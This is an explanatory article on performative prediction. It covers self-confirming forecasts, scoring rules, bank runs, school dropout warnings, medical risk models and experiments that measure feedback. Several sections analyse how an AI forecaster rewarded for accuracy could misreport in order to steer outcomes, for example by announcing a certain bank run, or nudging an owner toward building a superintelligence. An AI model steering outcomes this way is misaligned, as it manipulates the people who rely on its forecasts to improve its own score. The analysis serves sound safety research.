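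A forecaster may gain from steering even when b is zero, since b describes only the average outcome. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the average is fixed but the noise is proportional to the forecast. Suppose the average is 100 and the standard deviation is half of whatever the forecaster announces. The honest forecast of 100 has an expected squared error of 2,500. Announcing 80 adds 400 for missing the average by 20, but it reduces the variance from 2,500 to 1,600, for a total of 2,000. Someone who measured only the effect on the average would find no feedback and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster couldn't gain by steering.

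The forecaster may also gain by changing which event it is scored on. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts traffic on two roads, where jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. If it falsely predicts a terrible jam on Route A, all the drivers take Route B. It then scores well for its accurate forecast of Route B, and nobody tests the false one. They find that if the harder event has a probability of 0.5 and the easier one 0.25, such a lie reduces the expected Brier loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. The lie changes which event takes place, but not how predictable either event is.

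### Learning the reaction

So far the forecaster has known the reaction function from the start, but it could also learn the function by experiment. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method. The organisation first deploys randomly chosen models and uses regression to estimate how the data respond. It then calculates which model would have the lowest loss if that estimate were correct.

They tested this on the credit simulator described earlier. Their two-stage method needed a few thousand samples. A more general method, which tries small random changes and moves in whatever direction lowers the loss, had not fully converged after a million. Both were more accurate than ordinary gradient-based retraining when people responded weakly, and the two-stage method did almost as well when the response was a million times stronger. The simulator suits the two-stage method because applicants'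 features shift linearly with the model's parameters. A lender with real borrowers would first have to find a workable description of their behaviour.

### How often honesty is optimal

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the coin is not a special case. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any p* strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction in which p* is the only self-confirming prediction but another report has a better expected score. The slope of this reaction is just below 1, so almost any report nearly matches the probability it produces. The forecaster can therefore choose the event's probability while losing very little accuracy. Since a strictly proper rule gives accurate forecasts of some probabilities a better expected score than others, the forecaster can find a report that beats p*.

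They also consider a reaction that is a smooth curve drawn at random. Under mild conditions on how the curve is drawn, the probability is zero that any report strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-confirming and optimal. For the Brier loss, the two changes listed earlier explain why. At p* the effect of learning is zero, so a small misreport of size h adds only about a constant times h² to the expected loss, while steering can reduce the loss by an amount proportional to h. For small enough h, the reduction is larger. The benefit from steering disappears only if the reaction is exactly flat at p* or p* is exactly one half, and a random curve has probability zero of meeting either condition.

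This result doesn't show how large the error is, and announcing 0.6001 instead of 0.6 would do little harm. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also derive limits on the error. For the Brier loss with two outcomes, if the slope of the reaction never exceeds L in absolute value, the best report misses the true probability by at most L/2. If L is below 1, the report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of p*. At L = 0.3 these limits are 15 and 21 percentage points, while the actual distances for the coin at p* = 0.6 are 5 and 7.5. Their simulations reach both limits for slopes up to one half, so the limits can't be tightened for those slopes without knowing more about the reaction.

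The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, limits the miss to about 0.22 times L. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier loss does, so the forecaster never reports certainty while the event remains uncertain. The forecaster may still steer a great deal. With p* = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the best report under this score is about 0.973 and the true probability is about 0.90, compared with 1 and 0.92 under the Brier loss. With only two outcomes, specially designed scoring rules can make the miss as small as desired.

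With more outcomes, the forecaster has more ways to steer. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reactions for an event with five possible results and found the best report for 948 of them. The average straight-line distance from the best report's five probabilities was 0.100 to the true probabilities and 0.152 to the self-confirming ones. If a report were wrong about only two of the five results, a distance of 0.1 would mean an error of about seven percentage points in each.

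The misses varied widely, with a quarter below 0.042 and a quarter above 0.138. They correlated more closely with how far the self-confirming forecast was from giving all five results equal chances (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31). This fits the account of the forecaster's incentives, since a forecaster whose honest report is close to equal chances has little to gain from a small push in any direction. But the reactions were random matrices, not models of any particular public, and the averages would change if the researchers drew them differently.

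### Acting before or alongside the world

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the difference between stable and optimal reports as a game. One player chooses the report, and the other chooses the probabilities and wants them to match the reaction to that report. If both move at once, the forecaster has to take the probabilities as given and does best by reporting them accurately, so the only equilibria are self-confirming predictions. If the forecaster moves first and knows how the other player will respond, it picks the report that will score best after that response, which is the steering solution.

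Some learning methods behave like the player who takes the probabilities as given. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) studies methods that adjust forecasts until these match how often the event happens, both overall and within many groups of cases. He proves that, for yes-or-no events and squared loss, such methods reach stable predictions, which are not necessarily optimal. With the coin, a steering forecaster announces 0.675, but heads comes up only 62.25 percent of the time. A method that corrects such mismatches would lower the forecast, making heads less likely, and would stop only at 0.6, where the expected loss is higher than at 0.675.

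## A bank run with several self-confirming forecasts

A straight-line reaction function has only one self-confirming prediction unless its slope is exactly 1. A curved one can have several, so more than one forecast can be accurate if announced. The standard example is a bank that is fairly safe if depositors hear that it is safe, but likely to suffer a run if they hear that it isn't.

### Several answers need strong positive feedback

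Suppose the prediction is a probability and the reaction function f is continuous, so at least one self-confirming prediction exists. If f has a negative slope everywhere, there is exactly one:

1. Raising the prediction p lowers the outcome f(p).
2. The miss, f(p) − p, therefore falls for two reasons: f(p) is smaller, and the amount subtracted from it is larger.
3. A quantity that always falls can equal zero only once, so at most one prediction has a miss of zero.

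The same argument works for positive feedback if the slope is below 1 everywhere. When the prediction rises, the outcome rises by less, so the miss still falls.

Now suppose that f is smooth and has two self-confirming predictions with none between them. The miss is zero at both and nowhere in between. If it is positive in between, it must have risen after the lower one. If it is negative in between, it must rise again to reach zero at the higher one. In both cases the miss rises somewhere, which means that the outcome rises faster than the prediction there, so the slope is above 1. (If f runs along the diagonal for a stretch, the slope there is exactly 1 and every prediction on that stretch comes true.)

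A slope above 1 doesn't guarantee several self-confirming forecasts. Suppose the probability of an event rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as the forecast rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and is constant outside that range. The slope reaches 2, but the probability there is far above the forecast, and the only self-confirming forecast is 0.8.

When forecasts are linked, two negative effects can combine into a positive one. Suppose a town can support one cinema and two companies are thinking of building there. A forecast that one company will build keeps the other away. Two pairs of forecasts are then self-confirming, one in which only the first company builds and one in which only the second does.

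### Why depositors may go either way

Banks can produce strong positive feedback because early withdrawals use up the money available to depositors who come later. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw before them. In a 1983 model by the economists Diamond and Dybvig, this means that even a bank with healthy assets has two possible outcomes, a run or no run. They suggested that a signal unrelated to the bank's health might determine which one occurs, provided everyone could see it. Economists call such a signal a sunspot.

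Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, tested this idea in the laboratory. Participants played depositors who chose whether to withdraw or wait, and saw randomly generated forecasts of how many people would withdraw. Each forecast gave either a minimum or a maximum number, chosen so that anyone who believed it would do best by helping it come true.

The experiment had three versions, which differed in how many depositors had to keep their money in the bank for that choice to pay more than withdrawing. When few were needed, all six groups soon stopped withdrawing, regardless of the forecasts. When many were needed, all six groups soon ended in runs. In the intermediate version, four of the six groups followed the random forecasts throughout, and the other two followed them at first but ended in runs.

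In theory, following the forecasts was an equilibrium in all three versions. But people followed them consistently only when they were unsure what the others would do, so you can't tell from payoffs alone how many self-confirming forecasts a real bank has. Group size may matter too, since in a similar game, groups much larger than ten coordinated only on running and never on following the announcements.

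Evidence from real banks is harder to interpret. In June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning the viability of the American bank IndyMac, and some people blamed him for the panic among its depositors. But such a letter also gives depositors information about the bank, which the laboratory forecasts did not.

### Three honest forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw, and an announced probability of p leads to an actual probability of

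f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the self-confirming forecasts. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the actual probability is below the forecast, and between 0.6 and 0.9 it is above.

The slopes at the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, respectively. Under full retraining, a small error shrinks by about 60 percent per round near 0.1 and by about 36 percent near 0.9, but grows by about 22 percent near 0.6. A forecaster who announces exactly 0.6 will be right, but retraining won't return to 0.6 after even a slight disturbance.

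The first forecast therefore determines where retraining ends. A first forecast of 0.59 falls to 0.13 after twenty rounds and approaches 0.1, while one of 0.61 rises to 0.86 in the same time and approaches 0.9. Correcting only part of each error slows this down but leads to the same final forecast, because the forecast never crosses 0.6. The halving search described earlier would find 0.1, only because its first announced forecast is 0.5 and the outcome, 0.476, is lower.

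### The forecast with the best score

An honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 if it gives a 60 percent chance of a run, and 0.09 if it gives either a 10 or a 90 percent chance. A forecaster restricted to honest reports would therefore have no reason to prefer a 10 percent chance of a run to a 90 percent chance.

A forecaster free to misreport can do better than either:

| Announced probability | Actual probability of a run | Expected Brier loss |
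|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Among reports near the low end, the one with the lowest loss is about 0.031, which understates the risk of a run by five percentage points. But the lowest loss overall comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6 percent likely.

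This is because forecasts can alarm these depositors slightly more effectively than reassure them. The most reassuring announcements leave about an 8 percent chance of a run, while the most alarming one leaves a 5.4 percent chance of no run, so the alarming announcement makes the result easier to predict. If those two figures were reversed, the same forecaster would reassure everyone.

The score depends only on the announced probability and whether a run happened, not on how much damage the run does. If a run costs a billion dollars, the expected cost is 100 million dollars after the honest forecast of 0.1 and 946 million after the forecast with the best score. To lower its expected scoring loss by 0.036, the forecaster raises the expected cost by 846 million dollars.

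Heitzig's startup example shows the same indifference even more clearly. His reaction function has self-confirming forecasts at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, with 0.8 unstable. Under his formula, the startup has a 5 percent chance of success if the forecaster announces certain failure, and a 95 percent chance if it announces certain success. Both announcements have an expected Brier loss of 0.05, the lowest possible, so a forecaster minimising that loss would have no reason to prefer the founder's success to her failure.

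Other scoring rules don't solve this problem, though they may break the tie. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, the self-confirming forecast with the best expected score never lies between two others. With two possible results, it must be the lowest or the highest. This is because an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the probability, sags in the middle, so its highest point on any range is at one of the ends.

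The scoring rule's designer can choose whether the forecaster prefers the highest or the lowest self-confirming forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule to keep the best report close to the truth. Under this rule, an honest forecast scores better the more probability it gives to the result the designer lists first. The forecaster therefore prefers a 0.9 chance of a run to a 0.1 chance if "run" is listed first, and the reverse if "no run" is. The designer can favour the safer forecast, but the forecaster still gains by selecting one future over another. Errors also matter far more at one end of the scale than at the other, which makes the rule impractical when it has to keep reports very close to the truth.

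### Starting point or score

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that a predictor would be safer if it took the current odds as given, as retraining does. The self-confirming forecast it reached would then depend on its starting forecast rather than on which outcome was easiest to predict.

The difference matters most when one system makes many forecasts. Suppose there are a thousand separate banks like this one. If the initial forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, retraining moves 60 percent of them to 0.1 and the rest to 0.9, and about 420 banks suffer runs. If every forecast starts at 0.5, only about 100 banks suffer runs. A forecaster that knows the reaction function and minimises Brier loss forecasts a run with probability 1 at every bank, and about 946 suffer runs.

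A forecaster might also steer by trial and error, changing its forecast slightly and keeping the change if its expected loss falls. Where it ends up depends on where it starts, as with retraining, but the dividing line is different. The expected loss is highest at a forecast of about 0.52, so the forecaster moves towards 0.031 if it starts below 0.52 and towards 1 if it starts above. From a start of 0.55, retraining leads to a forecast of 0.1, while trial and error leads the forecaster to announce that a run is certain.

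Letting the starting point determine the final forecast isn't necessarily safe. A model first trained on data from a banking panic might start with a forecast above 0.6, and retraining would then keep the panic going. Someone who wanted a run could also choose such a starting forecast deliberately. Retraining adds no further bias toward a particular forecast, but it doesn't remove the influence of whatever determined the starting point.

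A forecaster can also steer towards a bad result when there is only one self-confirming forecast. When the slope is just below 1, the forecast with the lowest expected loss can be almost at the opposite end of the scale from the self-confirming one. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.2 for any forecast up to 0.2, and above that rises by 0.97 points for each point the forecast rises. The only self-confirming forecast is 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.16. Forecasting a run with certainty makes it 97.6 percent likely and lowers the expected loss to 0.024.

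### Armstrong's perverse donor

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that a self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad even if the forecaster means no harm. In his post *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the charity to predict the donation. The donor then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction, or gives nothing if the prediction is zero. The only accurate prediction is zero, so a charity that predicts accurately gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

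The amount on the original cheque makes no difference to either result. Armstrong concludes that a self-confirming prediction can be far from what would have happened without a prediction. If the charity met many donors who subtract £1 and always predicted the last amount it had received, its prediction would fall by £1 with each donation until it reached zero.

The example depends on a gain of exactly 1 between the limits, where every prediction is wrong by only £1. A tiny change in the donor's behaviour can therefore move the accurate prediction from one extreme to the other. For a straight line, adding £1 to the outcome at every prediction moves the self-confirming prediction by £100 when b = 0.99, but by only 67 pence when b = −0.5. Strong positive feedback thus makes the argument much more powerful, although a self-confirming prediction can be harmful under negative feedback too.

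One commenter on the post objected that any arbitrary scenario can be arbitrarily bad. This is a fair point about likelihood, since the example doesn't show that bad self-confirming predictions are common. But the example does show that there is no limit to how bad the consequences of a self-confirming prediction can be. Armstrong says few donors would behave this way. He also thinks real self-fulfilling predictions mostly occur where events could have gone in several directions anyway.

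He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that earns £100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI predicts zero, she may assume that it has foreseen a disaster and close the company, which makes the prediction true. If it predicts ten million, she may look for the one project that could earn so much and put all her money into it. In his most exotic example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell "SUPERINT" when read as positions in the alphabet, and the owner responds by building a superintelligence that earns her exactly that sum.

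Another objection in the comments is that a simple predictor trained on past events couldn't find such answers, because its data contain nothing like them. Armstrong replies that the predictor might learn to find them gradually, starting with ordinary forecasts that slightly change what people do. Whether training rewards that kind of learning is a separate question from whether the harmful answers exist.

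### Letting someone accountable choose

Having several honest forecasts to choose from can also be an advantage. If both 0.1 and 0.9 would be accurate, a central bank could publish 0.1 and prevent most of the runs that 0.9 would cause. It wouldn't have to deceive anyone, because the risk would be 10 percent once depositors had heard the forecast. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Reserve announced that its funds transfer system was "fully operational", and Arifovic and Jiang report that observers credited such messages with helping to maintain confidence.

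Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose leaving this choice to a program outside the predictor, with explicit criteria that people can audit. The program could, for instance, release the self-confirming forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. For the newspaper's bank, that forecast would be 0.1.

Heitzig objects that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom it has to choose. He would rather it report a set of probabilities by a fixed rule. His objection is strongest when the predictor makes the choice and nobody can see why. A published rule made by an accountable institution is easier to challenge. It still depends on the predictor's estimates of harm, though, and an error in those could lead the program to choose the wrong forecast.

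People may also disagree about which outcome is better. Most would prefer a solvent bank to survive. It is less obvious that an oracle should help a founder raise money by choosing an optimistic forecast over a pessimistic one that would be equally accurate, since her competitors and investors might prefer a different outcome.

An accountable chooser can help only if at least one of the self-confirming forecasts leads to an acceptable result. Under negative feedback, there is at most one such forecast. If its consequences are bad, the institution can publish it anyway, say nothing, or announce a forecast it knows to be false.

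## Forecasts about pupils, patients and choices: measuring the feedback

In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the formula for the reaction function was given. In practice someone has to estimate the function, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't help. Suppose a hospital forecasts that each of a thousand similar patients has a 60 percent chance of returning within a month, and about 600 return. The forecast may have had no effect, but the same result would follow from positive feedback, with f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, or from negative feedback, with f(p) = 0.78 − 0.3p. Both functions equal 0.6 when p is 0.6.

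The hospital can't measure the gain by comparing patients with different forecasts either. If its forecasts are well calibrated, 80 percent of patients with a forecast of 0.8 return, and 40 percent of those with a forecast of 0.4 return. Outcomes then rise one for one with forecasts, whatever the gain. The comparison mixes the effect of the forecasts with the differences in health that led to those forecasts.

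### Assigning forecasts at random

Researchers can separate the two by letting chance decide which forecast each person sees. Suppose half the subjects see a forecast of 0.4, and 50 percent of them have the outcome. The other half see 0.6, and 56 percent of them have it. The groups differ only in what they saw, so

b = (0.56 − 0.50)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.3

If the reaction function is a straight line, it must be 0.38 + 0.3p, and the self-confirming forecast is about 0.54. Nobody in the experiment saw that forecast.

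Such an experiment needs many subjects. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for b runs from about 0.08 to 0.52. With 100 in each group, it runs from −0.39 to 0.99, so even the sign of b is unclear. Showing forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would make the estimate about three times as precise, but the experiment couldn't show whether the function curves between two forecasts that far apart.

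Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, generalise this approach. They treat the probability of an outcome as a function of both the person and the prediction, and assume that the prediction doesn't change the person's other characteristics. This assumption suits forecasts of whether pupils will graduate, but not credit scores that loan applicants improve by closing credit lines. They prove that a learner with enough randomised data can build a single model of how outcomes respond to predictions, and that this model yields nearly the best decisions, within a chosen class of rules, for many different goals. A school could use the model to find the most accurate forecast or the one that leads the most pupils to graduate, and a forecaster that wanted to steer outcomes could use the same data to learn how.

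Randomising forecasts means giving some people numbers that the forecaster believes are wrong. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, but not for telling doctors which patients are likely to die. Researchers can instead randomise who receives a forecast, but this compares a forecast with no forecast, so it doesn't measure b directly. They can also look for a cutoff around which nearly identical people are treated differently.

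### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System provided such a cutoff. From 2012 to 2023 it estimated each middle-school pupil's probability of graduating on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil, the school and the district. It labelled the roughly 11 percent of pupils who scored below about 0.755 as high risk, those slightly above as moderate risk and the rest as low risk. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first.

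A successful warning should produce negative feedback, because a low forecast brings help and the help makes graduation more likely. Fewer than 70 percent of high-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk and nearly 97 percent of low-risk pupils. This gap doesn't show that the warnings made graduation less likely, because high-risk pupils were already more likely to drop out.

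Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, therefore compared pupils just below the cutoff with pupils just above it, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. A pupil with a score of 0.754 is hardly different from one with 0.756, but only the first is labelled high risk. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2 to 11.6). At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

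An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The data are consistent with that effect, but also with no effect or one twice as large. Farina and Perdomo cite the jump as an established fact, which the original estimate doesn't support.

The labels correspond very roughly to forecasts. A counsellor who knew the graduation rates would read "high risk" as about a 70 percent chance of graduating and "moderate risk" as 83 percent. Moving a pupil from moderate to high risk then lowers the forecast by 13 points and raises the outcome by 4.8 points, so the gain is about −0.37, with an interval from about −0.9 to 0.15.

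Even a precise estimate would apply only to pupils near the cutoff, not to a pupil with a score of 0.3, whom teachers had probably noticed already. It might also overstate the benefit. If counsellors have a fixed number of hours, some of the time they give high-risk pupils may be taken from pupils just above the cutoff, which would widen the gap between the two groups without raising the total number of graduates.

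The estimate also doesn't show how the label worked. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what help schools gave in response to the scores. If the label had no effect, the schools may have done nothing or given help that didn't work.

The label could also discourage pupils, which would be positive feedback. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk. She objected that by labelling children this way, "you're not even giving them a chance". Interviews can't show how common this reaction is. If both effects occur, the jump at the cutoff measures only their sum.

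Perdomo and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't depend on the cutoff. If the scores influence graduation, knowing a pupil's score should improve a prediction of graduation even after accounting for everything used to calculate the score. This test didn't establish an effect either.

The scores consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. Kim and Perdomo point out that successful help makes scores look too low, because pupils who would have dropped out graduate instead. But among White pupils with a score of about 0.35, roughly 80 percent graduated. Help that raises the graduation rate by five points can't explain a 45-point gap unless it works far better for pupils with the lowest scores, so most of the error probably came from the model.

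Experiments on access to warning systems have found little effect. In a 2014 trial described by Perdomo and colleagues, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt one. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades, and a year was too short to measure any effect on graduation.

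### Patients and treatment cutoffs

Medical forecasts can produce negative or positive feedback, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts the two. A forecast that a patient will soon return to hospital may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A forecast that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

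The second case is hard to learn from even if the forecast did not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment might have died anyway. The gain is then zero, but the hospital's records look the same as they would if the forecast had caused the death.

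The records can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. If a model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant patients, they no longer get the machine and their survival may worsen. Later improvements in the machine might have saved some of them, but the hospital would not find out.

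A common check on a medical model is its discrimination, or how well it ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

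Their main example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and decides to treat only patients with good forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

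In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 percent of the slow-growing group and 40 percent of the fast-growing group survive. Without it, only 20 percent of the fast-growing group survive. When the centre uses the model to withhold radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, overall survival falls from 50 to 40 percent, while the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model ranks patients better because its use has widened the survival gap between the two groups.

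The reverse can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. If a model identifies people likely to have a heart attack and medication protects them, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it, even though it had helped doctors prevent heart attacks.

Whether a change in AUC is good news therefore depends on who received treatment before the model was introduced. The table gives the result from van Amsterdam and colleagues for two groups of patients. It covers the cases where everyone or no one received treatment before the model, and only one group receives it afterwards.

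| Who is treated under the model | Who was treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In the simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not extreme. The simulations used no patient data, so they show that such harm is possible but not how often it occurs.

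Calibration behaves differently from the AUC. In the radiotherapy example, the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 percent chance of survival, but after deployment only 20 percent survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. If one forecast matches a group's survival rate at both times, the rate hasn't changed, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect.

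A perfectly calibrated model can still do harm. If the cancer centre retrains its model on the new data, the forecast for fast-growing tumours becomes 0.2. That is accurate, but if the centre treats only patients with forecasts above 0.5, these patients still get no radiotherapy. If the cutoff were 0.3 instead, they would have two self-confirming forecasts, 0.2 and 0.4. Twice as many would survive under the second, but calibration gives no reason to prefer it.

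Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether a model helps patients. Researchers give a randomly chosen group of caregivers access to the model, then compare how their patients fare with how the other caregivers' patients fare. The trial measures the benefit directly, so researchers don't have to interpret a change in accuracy.

### Choosing after an AI has predicted the choice

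People may also react to a forecast of their own behaviour. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take only Box B or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. The prediction was fixed before they chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

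Many participants gave up the dollar anyway. In the second of four studies, 45 percent took only Box B when told that an AI had made the prediction, and 42 percent did so when they had also chatted with the AI first. Only 15.3 percent did so when a random generator had filled the box. No AI actually made a prediction, and participants didn't see the supposed prediction before choosing, so these results show the effect of believing that a prediction exists, but not how behaviour changes with its content.

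The fourth study varied what the AI predicted. In each of five rounds, 201 people faced the same choice and then learned what the AI had predicted. The study randomly assigned 100 of them to an AI that always predicted one box and 101 to an AI that always predicted two. Neither AI changed its prediction, but their combined accuracy rose from 50.7 percent in the first round to 59.2 percent in the last.

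The design is the same as in the worked example, with forecasts of 1 and 0 for taking only Box B. Because the groups are almost the same size, the gain is about twice the accuracy, minus 1. The gain is 0.01 in the first round, when participants could not know what the AI predicted, and 0.18 in the fifth.

Almost all the change came from people whose AI predicted two boxes. By the last round only 30.6 percent of them took Box B alone, while the share in the other group had stayed at about 49 percent. Without the second group, researchers couldn't have told whether the prediction mattered or whether people become more likely to take two boxes with practice. The steady share in that group makes practice alone an unlikely explanation.

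Naito and Shirado describe the result as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the prediction also determined the payments. When the AI always predicted two boxes, anyone who took only Box B earned nothing, so people could have learned from the payments alone to take both. With the other AI, taking only Box B paid $3. An experiment that varied the announced prediction while keeping the payments fixed could separate the effect of the prediction from that of the payments.

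Whatever the cause, the people had changed, while the AI was doing exactly what it did in the first round. An observer who saw only the accuracy figures might wrongly think the AI was learning to predict people.

### How far a firm can move people

Outsiders rarely know a platform's reaction function, but they may still be able to tell whether the platform could steer its users. They only need a lower bound on its performative power, the largest average change in people's data that the platform could cause. If one action changes people's data by a certain amount on average, the platform's performative power is at least that large.

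Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 experiment that applied this idea to online search, using a browser extension to run a randomised test of how a result's position affects clicks. Suppose users click a result 25 percent of the time when it is in first place and 15 percent when it is in second. A search engine that can swap the top two results by slightly changing its scores then has a performative power of at least 0.10 over clicks on that result. This bound depends on the assumption that one user's clicks don't affect another's.

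The investigator must choose whose behaviour to measure. A video platform may have little power over how long viewers watch but a great deal over what creators produce. Hardt and colleagues find in a theoretical model that a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to individuals. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, their power can fall to zero, because users who dislike one firm's demands can switch.

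Performative power measures the size of an effect but not its sign. Suppose a new recommendation makes half of a platform's viewers watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less. The average viewing time doesn't change, but performative power is at least ten minutes, because it averages the distance each person moves. A firm could therefore have a lot of power even if an experiment showed no change in the average outcome.

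### Detecting feedback in a stream of data

Organisations often monitor incoming data for drift, meaning a change in the cases that arrive or in how they turn out. Ordinary drift detectors can't show whether the model caused the change. A bank may see more loan applications of a certain kind because it has been approving them, or because the economy has changed.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector called CheckerBoard, which runs a small experiment on the stream of cases. It divides the range of one feature, such as income, into bands. In place of the model's predictions, it assigns 1 to cases in alternate bands and 0 to the rest. After a fixed number of cases it swaps the predictions, and it keeps swapping them. If approvals attract similar applicants, cases should become more common in the bands that currently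 have the favourable prediction. If the feedback is negative, they should become rarer there. A statistical test then checks whether the changes follow the pattern of predictions.

On artificial data, CheckerBoard detected strong positive and negative feedback in most or all runs, but often missed weak feedback. It also raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs without feedback, far more than the 1 percent expected from its significance threshold. On real datasets with artificial feedback added, it worked well for loans and water quality but failed for credit card fraud, where only 0.172 percent of cases were fraudulent.

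A standard detector that checks for rising errors found none of the feedback, because here the feedback made the model more accurate. A second detector, which monitors the features themselves, found most of the feedback when paired with a model that caused it, but can't identify the cause.

CheckerBoard also worked less well when the deployed model handled more of the cases. Once such a model has pushed the data into a stable state, the data stop changing, so there is no drift to detect. An organisation that wants to know whether its model influences the data should therefore test early, or disturb the stable state later. Either way, it must give some cases predictions it knows may be wrong. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that this may be unethical in some settings.

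### When the average gain misleads

A single estimate of b can hide opposite reactions. Some of Naito and Shirado's participants took only Box B because they expected the AI to have foreseen it. Others wrote that they had tried to do the opposite of what it would predict.

Suppose a low forecast brings help to half the pupils in a district, for a gain of −0.4, and discourages the other half, for a gain of +0.4. A randomised experiment on all of them would find an average gain of zero. If the district must give everyone the same forecast, zero is the right figure for predicting the overall graduation rate. But if its model can tell the two groups apart, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would score better by hedging for the first group and exaggerating for the second.

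Researchers can look for such differences by estimating the gain separately for each group, but smaller groups give less precise estimates. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear differences between groups of Wisconsin pupils. Since they couldn't rule out a zero effect even for all pupils together, they could easily have missed a difference in sign between groups.

The sign of the feedback can also change with the level of the forecast. Suppose 40 percent of a group of patients die if doctors hear that the risk of death is 0.3. If doctors hear 0.6, they treat the patients more intensively and 30 percent die. If they hear 0.9, they give up on some patients and 40 percent die. The gain is about −0.33 over the first interval and 0.33 over the second. An experiment that used only 0.3 and 0.9 would find no feedback, even though deaths would be 10 percentage points lower with a forecast of 0.6 than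 with either of those.

A forecast that a candidate will probably win an election may set off a bandwagon effect, but it may also make her supporters complacent or persuade her opponent's supporters that voting is pointless. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is largest, and the answer may differ between a close race and a likely landslide.

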